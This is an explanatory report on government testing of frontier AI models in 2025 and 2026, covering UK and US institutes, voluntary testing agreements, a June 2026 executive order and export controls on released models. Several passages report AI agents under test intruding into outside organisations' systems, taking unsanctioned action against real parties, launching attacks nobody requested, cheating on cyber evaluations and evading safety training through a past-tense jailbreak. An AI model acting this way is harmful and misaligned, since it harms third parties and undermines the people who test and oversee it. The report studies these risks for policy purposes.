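# Government and Company Proposals for National Security Testing of Frontier AI, International Standards and Public Funding

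## What governments test frontier models for, and what a standard is

In national security testing of frontier AI, a government, or someone acting on its behalf, tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for abilities that could do grave harm to a country. A single frontier model can write software, answer scientific questions and, when its makers set it up as an "agent", work through long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. Two government bodies already do such testing: Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the United States' CAISI, a centre inside the standards institute NIST. In 2025 and 2026 governments, legislators and AI companies proposed going much further, with compulsory tests, new regulators, international standards and agreements between states. They also proposed spending public money to keep or gain a lead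 in the technology. The people making these proposals use some words, especially "testing" and "standard", to mean quite different things.

### The dangers

Cyberattack is the danger with the most evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It also reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose models in their operations. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them, and the review leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

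Governments also test whether models could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A model can supply details about pathogens and expert-quality laboratory instructions, but it is hard to say how much this helps a novice who still has to get materials and equipment. In 2025 several developers tested new models, could not rule out such help, and released the models with extra safeguards (the training, filters and access limits that keep a model from giving dangerous assistance). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American centre's mission page, says the centre will concentrate on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. (The long name has been CAISI's official one since autumn 2026; an executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of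 "artificial intelligence".) The list omits nuclear weapons, though the Department of Energy, which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, has experts in the government's testing group.

Loss of control is less settled as a subject of government testing. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, treats loss of control as a threat to national security and notes that California's Senate Bill 53 and a bill in the US Senate already address it. CAISI's mission page does not mention it. In October 2026, however, NIST,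 the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent acts without instruction and undermines its operator's controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Such an agent is a much smaller problem than a system nobody can stop, because its operator can still shut it down. But officials can observe and test for this behaviour, which probably explains why government guidance covered it first.

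### Why a developer's own tests may not settle the matter

A company has advantages in testing its own models. Its staff know what went into the training, can use as much computing power on the tests as they like, and have versions that no outsider has seen. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Why would a government repeat the work?

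One reason for governments to do this testing is that some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Judging whether a model's advice about a weapon is good requires knowing how the weapon works, and many of the people who know work for the government and may not tell the company. CAISI convenes a group for this purpose, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST lists experts in it from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The argument from secrecy is strongest for nuclear and biological weapons. It is weaker for hacking, because private companies have much of the expertise and UK AISI describes its cyber tests openly, although Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of cyber capability.

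A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, while much of the harm from a bad release would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an ordinary market failure, which can occur even when companies act in good faith. The company has the best view of its test results, but it also has a reason to interpret them favorably and may not share them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, objects on these grounds to testing by an industry-funded body, because the measurement would take place inside the institutions being measured. Taylor helped set up the federal testing effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company. He also blames the government, saying that its evaluation team lacked both the funding and the access to work alongside developers, and he thinks that gap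 has not closed.

A third difficulty, which even wholly disinterested companies would face, is the lack of common measures. Many benchmarks don't measure the skill they are meant to. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Testers also follow different procedures, which outsiders often cannot see. If two companies each announce that their model is safe by their own test, nobody can tell which model is safer. A government body that sets every company's model the same tasks can at least compare them. *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that UK AISI has done this for cyber skills since 2023.

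Government tests have the same weaknesses as other pre-release tests. Their results poorly predict what happens once a model is in use, and models have become better at telling a test from real work, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden. Models also exploit loopholes in the tasks. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

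### What an evaluation does

UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good worked example because the institute published both the set-up and the scores.

Pre-deployment evaluation happens before a model's release, so the developer has to give evaluators access, often to a version that ordinary users will never see. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. Removing safeguards is useful because when a model refuses to help with an attack, the tester can't find out how much help it could give somebody who got around the refusal.

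Next the evaluators set tasks, the simplest of which are questions with known answers. In "capture-the-flag" exercises, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. These tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack involves dozens of steps in sequence. UK AISI therefore also built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network where the model must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

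The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The model took over the simulated network in three of its ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still rising when the model reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to use more tokens should expect better results.

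A bare score means little to a minister, so evaluators compare it with a human baseline or a threshold. For the whole simulated attack, the institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. On its chemistry and biology questions, experts averaged 48% and 38% respectively, and the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in biology. Answering exam questions well is still some way from producing a working weapon. A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, above which a developer must do something, such as add safeguards, tell the government or hold the model back. Setting it requires a judgement about how much risk to accept, which tests cannot provide.

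Finally, the evaluators write a report, which should give the limits of the tests as well as the scores. In UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, about industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is little evidence of how it would do against industrial targets. Some reports are shared only with the developer and the government. Others are public, such as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which the two institutes placed a Chinese model significantly below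 the most recent frontier models.

### Capability, safeguard and approval

The Mythos Preview test measured a capability, meaning what the model can do for someone who wants its help. Testers check safeguards separately through red-teaming, in which they play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model with its protections on. Sometimes this takes very little effort. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes how UK AISI tested the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks and assessed its safeguards separately.

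The capability and safeguard results can suggest different levels of risk. A very capable model whose safeguards hold may be less dangerous in public hands than a weaker one that has none. For open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, the risk assessment depends almost entirely on the capability result, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall a copy.

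Neither exercise covers what a model does when nobody has asked it to attack anything, which researchers call its propensity. The Mythos Preview evaluators explicitly directed the model to attack, so their scores don't measure propensity. Testing for it is newer. In September 2026, UK AISI published a simulation study in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out attacks outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

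Approval requires an authority with the power to refuse. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing as helping companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", which leaves the decisions with the companies. NIST's announcement of May 2026 similarly refers to "voluntary product improvements". Under arrangements like these, a company can receive an alarming report and still release the model immediately. A law could make testing compulsory without removing that freedom. Only licensing, also called preclearance, removes it, because the company then has to wait for an authority to approve the release. Much of the dispute over "mandatory testing" is about whether it would turn into licensing.

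### Standard, commitment, regulation, treaty

A technical standard is an agreed method or specification. For a cyber evaluation, it might specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the token budget and how to report uncertainty. It is binding only when a law or contract refers to it. Taylor's example is FIPS 140, a federal standard for the components that encrypt data. NIST has run the validation programme since 1995, and Taylor says federal purchasing built the market for components that pass. He would like agencies to buy AI systems in the same way. The analogy is imperfect because an encryption component has a precise specification to meet, while nobody can yet give a comparable guarantee about a general-purpose model. Most standards for frontier AI have yet to be written, and an international network of government institutes is still publishing lists of "key practices and open questions"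 in measurement.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that the company can revise, however detailed or sincere it is, and a company that breaks one usually suffers only embarrassment. The companies' safety frameworks and their testing agreements with CAISI are voluntary commitments. A regulation carries a legal penalty and binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. However, legislation takes years, and the models change in that time. A law that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them may also miss a model that becomes more capable by using extra computing power when it runs.

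A treaty binds states, and it affects companies only when their own government passes laws to carry it out. A treaty's appeal is that a country can regulate strictly without losing its developers to a laxer one. Bengio and colleagues list drawbacks including lost sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with their own rules, and slow negotiations. A summit declaration can look like a treaty but create no legal duty.

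The same test can take all of these forms in turn. NIST might write up a method for measuring biological risk, a company might promise to use it, a legislature might then require it, and several countries might agree by treaty to require it. A politician or chief executive who calls for "international standards" may mean any of these stages.

### The events of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview made frontier model testing a concern for governments as well as specialists. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, people disagreed about how large an advance it was, and governments wanted somebody other than Anthropic to check. UK AISI, which had early access, confirmed that it was a step up. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then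 exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, though the institute could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Because GPT-5.5 came from a different company, governments could not treat the problem as limited to one developer.

The worry changed in the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed, one after another, that models under test had entered the systems of outside organisations. In the best-known case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four companies disclosed between July and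 October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is higher, though he sells security. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) rejects the idea that the machines broke out by themselves, because people at OpenAI had lowered the model's limits, designed the enclosure and chosen its tools, and could have chosen otherwise. That is a fair point, and it also applies to governments. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so handing the tests to a public body would not have removed the danger.

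## Voluntary testing agreements in the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI can examine a company's unreleased models only with the company's permission. Since 2024, the American government has set out these permissions in memoranda of understanding, which describe how two parties intend to work together but are not normally legally binding.

### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

NIST announced the first two memoranda, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's original name) access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study together how to measure dangerous capabilities and reduce the risks. The institute would also suggest safety improvements, working closely with its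 British counterpart. The US institute was then about nine months old and existed because of an executive order by President Biden, so no statute prevented a later president from changing it.

In November 2024 the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce to draw on the expertise of other agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories among the founding members. The taskforce's remit was wider than the examples on CAISI's current mission page because it included nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members were to jointly develop new tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming.

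Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute and gave it a new mission on 3 June 2025. In a statement quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The renamed centre was to strengthen American innovation and look for threats in foreign systems, such as backdoors (hidden ways into a system). But Lutnick kept voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of national security risks among its tasks. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre had been expected to turn from safety to acceleration. It continued testing, however, and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so its work seems to have changed a good deal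 less than the rhetoric.

NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Attitudes in Washington had changed by then. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month earlier, and on 4 May news outlets reported that the administration was considering preclearance of new models. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. The centre therefore had agreements with five large American developers.

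The new agreements allow CAISI to test a model before and after its public release. Later tests are useful because attackers find new ways around safeguards and companies alter models after release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. In classified settings, they can ask the model weapons questions that would themselves reveal secrets.

NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number is hard to interpret because NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or describe the tests, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a single set of questions to weeks of red-teaming.

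### What the terms leave open

NIST's announcement is a few paragraphs long and omits several terms that affect how useful a test is. One is how long before release a company must hand over its model. An evaluator with three days can run a standard set of questions, but a long simulated attack or a serious search for ways around the safeguards takes more time. Another is whether the company chooses which version to submit. If the company keeps improving the model after the test, the results may describe a weaker model than the one the public eventually gets.

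The announcement doesn't cover data retention either. A model without safeguards can produce working attack code or usable laboratory instructions during a test, and someone has to decide who stores the record, how long they keep it, and who may read it. Companies will worry about their trade secrets. Others may worry about the NSA, a founding member of TRAINS that gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the government would have to decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for its own use. NIST says the agreements support "information-sharing" but gives no limits on who may receive the information.

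Most importantly, the announced terms do not require CAISI to warn anyone outside the government if a model does badly in testing. The company may still release the model, as under any voluntary arrangement.

The government can still act by other means, and in 2026 it did. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked Anthropic model days before it went offline. By Transformer's account, though, the evaluations had little influence, and the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. So a developer can't tell from a testing agreement how the government will respond to an alarming result. The government may do nothing, or it may stop the model under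 a law that isn't mentioned in the agreement.

### The halt to public reports

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The most detailed account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified cyber benchmark. CAISI could still evaluate models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down the announcement of 5 May while they finished the order.

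The sources gave no official reason for the halt beyond work on a new benchmark, which would not obviously require silence about old tests. Some officials read the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and some were annoyed that the order seemed to hand CAISI's existing work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross. Security concerns could justify some secrecy, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker choose tools, but they are a poor reason to withhold reports on DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download and test.

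Cairncross may already have been one of CAISI's managers at the time. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that Lutnick had invited him and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to manage the centre jointly. A senior Commerce Department official said the invitation was made around April.

OpenAI, one of the objectors, had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power, and in a policy blueprint it asked for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. According to Hindustan Times, White House advisers including the investor David Sacks worried instead that an overzealous testing process would slow deployment, whoever ran it.

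Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June. In the letter, which his office reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the administration's aim of securing critical systems and praised the NSA. But he argued that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and pointed out that CAISI's public work had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. He wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and CAISI to publish "to the extent possible", a modest request that leaves plenty of room to keep the most dangerous results secret.

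Publishing test results matters more under a voluntary scheme than under a compulsory one, because embarrassment is almost the only penalty for ignoring a bad result. If results aren't published, companies avoid that penalty, and customers and foreign governments lose an independent check on companies' claims.

The centre's management had been unstable since the spring. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. In October Reuters reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

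AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the news agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, because the office that raises the centre's standing would also decide what it may publish.

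### DualChem and the guidance on methods

Some results still reached the public through a company. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISI. The two had worked together since February 2025 under a research and development agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. CAISI chose chemistry as the subject.

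DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing and synthesising molecules. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. It reported that they typically got about half the answers right and that the best got about 67% right. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's dual-use risk was. Even when a model recognised that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

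The finding about refusals is probably the more useful of the two. If refusals don't follow risk and benefit at all, the safeguards aren't separating risky requests from beneficial ones, which is what would justify having them. Answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a mistake, because most people who ask about chemical synthesis have ordinary reasons, and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists.

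The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Sehwag said that her team wanted to learn how much "uplift" a novice gets, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A model's exam score doesn't measure that. Measuring it would require comparing how novices do on the same task with and without the model. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but this prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are any good. Scale has a commercial interest in the approach, which it told FedScoop it could repeat in any field the government cares about.

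NIST has continued to publish drafts on testing methods. Early in 2026 it asked for comments on automated benchmarks, and acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". On 24 November it released a second draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. The June halt therefore covered findings about particular models and left CAISI free to publish on methods.

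AI agents need their own testing methods. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed by AP, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests check only whether the booking is correct, so they miss any serious mistake the agent made along the way. Evaluators have to check every step, which is far more work than marking an answer.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no power to make a company submit a model or to stop a release. But it has more than three times CAISI's staff, a much larger budget and, Transformer argues, more influence inside its own government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also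 advises the prime minister on AI.

According to Transformer, OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately. The documents show that both companies gave a foreign government enough access to find real faults, and then acknowledged those faults publicly.

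UK AISI tests models repeatedly because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A later saved version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version in April 2026.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the model had become twice as good. Three successes in ten are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their scores would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. The later score makes an improvement more likely but does not establish it. The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of full takeovers, because it also includes progress in runs that failed near the end. The exact rate may not matter much to a defender,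 since an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work.

The September 2026 study of GPT-6 Astra concerned propensity, and it found that the model launched attacks no one had requested. A high capability score is a concern mainly when someone malicious uses the model, but unrequested attacks also matter to honest users, because an agent might attack a third party while doing an ordinary job for them. The simulation kept outsiders safe, but the frequency of attacks in it doesn't directly show how often they would happen in normal use.

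### The argument over access by consent

The clearest advantage of voluntary access is speed. CAISI announced agreements with three more companies four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That summer, members of Congress were still working on bills to write CAISI's duties into law. The parties to a memorandum can also change it as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature.

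Supporters of voluntary agreements also expect companies to be more candid. A company that chooses to cooperate may lend its engineers, explain how it trained the model and supply a version without safeguards, while a company compelled by law might hand over only what the statute requires. Developers have given CAISI models that they hadn't released to anyone, which lends this argument some support.

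But companies' candour depends on what the government does with the answers. They have good reason to help evaluators find problems if they believe an evaluation will lead to private advice, but a reason to show less if they believe it may lead to export controls. Hindustan Times cites analysts who thought the new order could affect how companies plan releases if they feared security officials would judge their models risky. The need for candour is therefore a reason to keep testers separate from the people who can block a model, whether or not testing is voluntary. Moving CAISI's leaders into the White House reduces that separation.

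The weapons laboratories and the NSA would know just as much if testing were compulsory, so expertise, the third advantage people usually claim for voluntary access, isn't a reason to prefer it. Developers' engineers are a partial exception, because their goodwill is hard to compel.

The main objection to voluntary agreements is that a developer can withhold its consent when a test matters most. A careful company that expects to do well has little to lose by agreeing, but one that is behind schedule and suspects a problem has a strong incentive to offer less testing time or a weaker version of its model, or to decline. Meta, one of the companies that disclosed intrusions by models under test in the summer of 2026, isn't among the five developers in NIST's announcements of 2024 and May 2026. That could have an innocent explanation, but the government could not have required Meta to sign.

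AP compares AI testing with car safety, where federal officials crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. AI testing depends more on the developer, because a regulator can buy a car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. The government can test open-weight models without permission, but only after they are released, so the results can't lead to changes before release.

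Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted examination of their safety practices by private evaluators, but the companies can limit the evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked AP what role government testing would then have. One answer is that a public body can use classified knowledge in its tests and doesn't need the developer's fees, though it still needs the developer's permission unless a law allows testing without it.

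The American government's cooperation in 2026 was also voluntary, a difficulty that the usual objection leaves out. In June the White House stopped the public reports, while OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI. A statute could require developers to provide models for testing and require CAISI to publish at least a summary, while leaving the decision to release with the company. Transformer argues more narrowly that writing CAISI's role into law would protect it from a hostile administration. UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers, but it shows that a voluntary scheme can produce detailed public results when a government wants them. Its position is safer than CAISI's mainly because British ministers have so far continued to support publishing such results.

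## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It set up a testing scheme, separate from CAISI's agreements, that covers only hacking ability and is run mainly by security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), fills three pages in the Federal Register and leaves the working rules to a framework that the White House finished around the end of July and has refused to publish.

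### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. They were the Treasury, the Defense Department (the "Department of War" in the order) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA. They had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent body, but the order gave NIST no decision-making power.

The departments first had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order gives no number or description for the threshold. It also leaves out the other dangers that governments test for, so a model that could help design a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would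 not count as covered, whatever CAISI found in its own tests.

The departments then had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. It lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development will count as covered. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. The two sides also choose "trusted partners", organisations that will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A power company, for instance, could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get access to the model.

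Under the text of the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners. The public may have to wait longer, because the order doesn't limit how long access can be restricted to those partners. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* and several other accounts instead describe the 30 days as the time before a model's release.

Section 3 has no rule for what happens if the government objects to what it finds. Its final clause, 3(c), provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for licensing, but they can still restrict a model under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the order.

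The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days, working with the NSA, CISA and industry. Models like Mythos can find flaws faster than software makers fix them. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations duplicating each other's searches, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which ones to repair first. The White House launched it on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the first filing in a lawsuit over the order's secrecy, the clearinghouse depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official said at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let that protection expire. Funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*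 (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### The draft that Trump rejected

The administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day and generally opposed regulating the industry. A legal commentary on Mondaq attributes the administration's change of course to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

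The first attempt at an order was apparently much stricter. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that the May draft would have required a 90-day review before release, given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, and required reports from companies developing powerful ones. AI companies objected that compulsory testing would slow them down while Chinese rivals faced no such rule, and that it would set a precedent for government control over releases. On 21 May Trump cancelled the planned signing out of concern that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". CBS News reports a similar reason for the cancellation.

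It is less certain that the draft would have compelled anyone. De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI governance, points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a president can't create a new duty for private companies by executive order unless a statute already gives him the power. De Mooy mentions the Defense Production Act as a law a president might use. So either the draft invoked a law of that kind, or "mandatory" was a loose description of a firm request. A later article on the same site, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026), mentions only that the earlier draft had a much longer review window.

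Officials have withheld a seven-page draft that might settle the question, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The draft is dated 24 May, three days after the cancelled signing, and includes discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, and the public lost access to both models worldwide. A limited set of "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first. The bureau lifted all its controls on both models on 30 June, ending what De Mooy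 counts as a nineteen-day shutdown. The Congressional Research Service, which has no stake in the lawsuit, also reports that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access, but the ninety-minute deadline is the plaintiff's allegation.

The directive relied on an export-control power that, according to Protect Democracy, nobody had ever used to control access to an AI model. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but Americans lost access as well, possibly because the company had ninety minutes to act and could hardly work out in that time which of its users were foreign. The directive did not rest on the executive order, and the order's testing framework did not yet exist.

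OpenAI had a similar experience two weeks later, but without a directive. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and said the government had asked it to limit access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had been planning to launch the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

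The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these two cases that release is now "voluntary" in name only. The think tank, which is hostile to the administration, calls the export controls a stark contradiction of clause 3(c). That seems legally wrong, because the clause limits only what officials may do under section 3. The think tank also says the administration punishes companies that don't comply with its requests. But Anthropic cannot have refused to join a framework that nobody had written, though it may have refused something else. It had also been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. The think tank acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

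Its practical point is much stronger. Altman's remark is good evidence that the government's request changed a release OpenAI had already planned. Nobody outside the talks knows what would have happened if OpenAI had refused, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its best products in an afternoon. A developer may still lawfully release a model without asking anyone, but after June 2026 a prudent one would ask first and probably wait for the answer. The effect on the developer is close to that of licensing, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

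The scheme's design adds to the pressure. In *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, hightechir observes that the benchmark is classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. Early access for trusted partners is also valuable to the developer, and the government helps choose those partners. The newsletter also raises the possibility that companies will ignore the framework if nothing forces them to take part. This looked less likely after the Fable episode.

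Courts have not yet settled the limits of the government's authority. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks the most important legal questions concern the First Amendment and whether creating and distributing a frontier model counts as protected expression. Anthropic has instead turned to Congress, circulating a draft bill that would let only the Commerce Department halt a model, and only if it persuaded a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

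### The framework and the records request

Officials and companies negotiated over the framework during the summer. At the start of July they were discussing benchmarks, timetables, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan. On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The White House planned to discuss it with industry partners the next day, according to WCBI's *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

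*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say what the framework contains, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report in which three people connected to the order described the unpublished framework. They said it covers closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and exempts open ones. They also said that models under review stay in secure environments and that the developer's own employees face limits on using them for 30 days. If the account is right, the exemption is a serious gap, because developers cannot recall open models after release. The limits on employees could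 also hurt a company more than a late launch would, because developers use their newest models in their own research.

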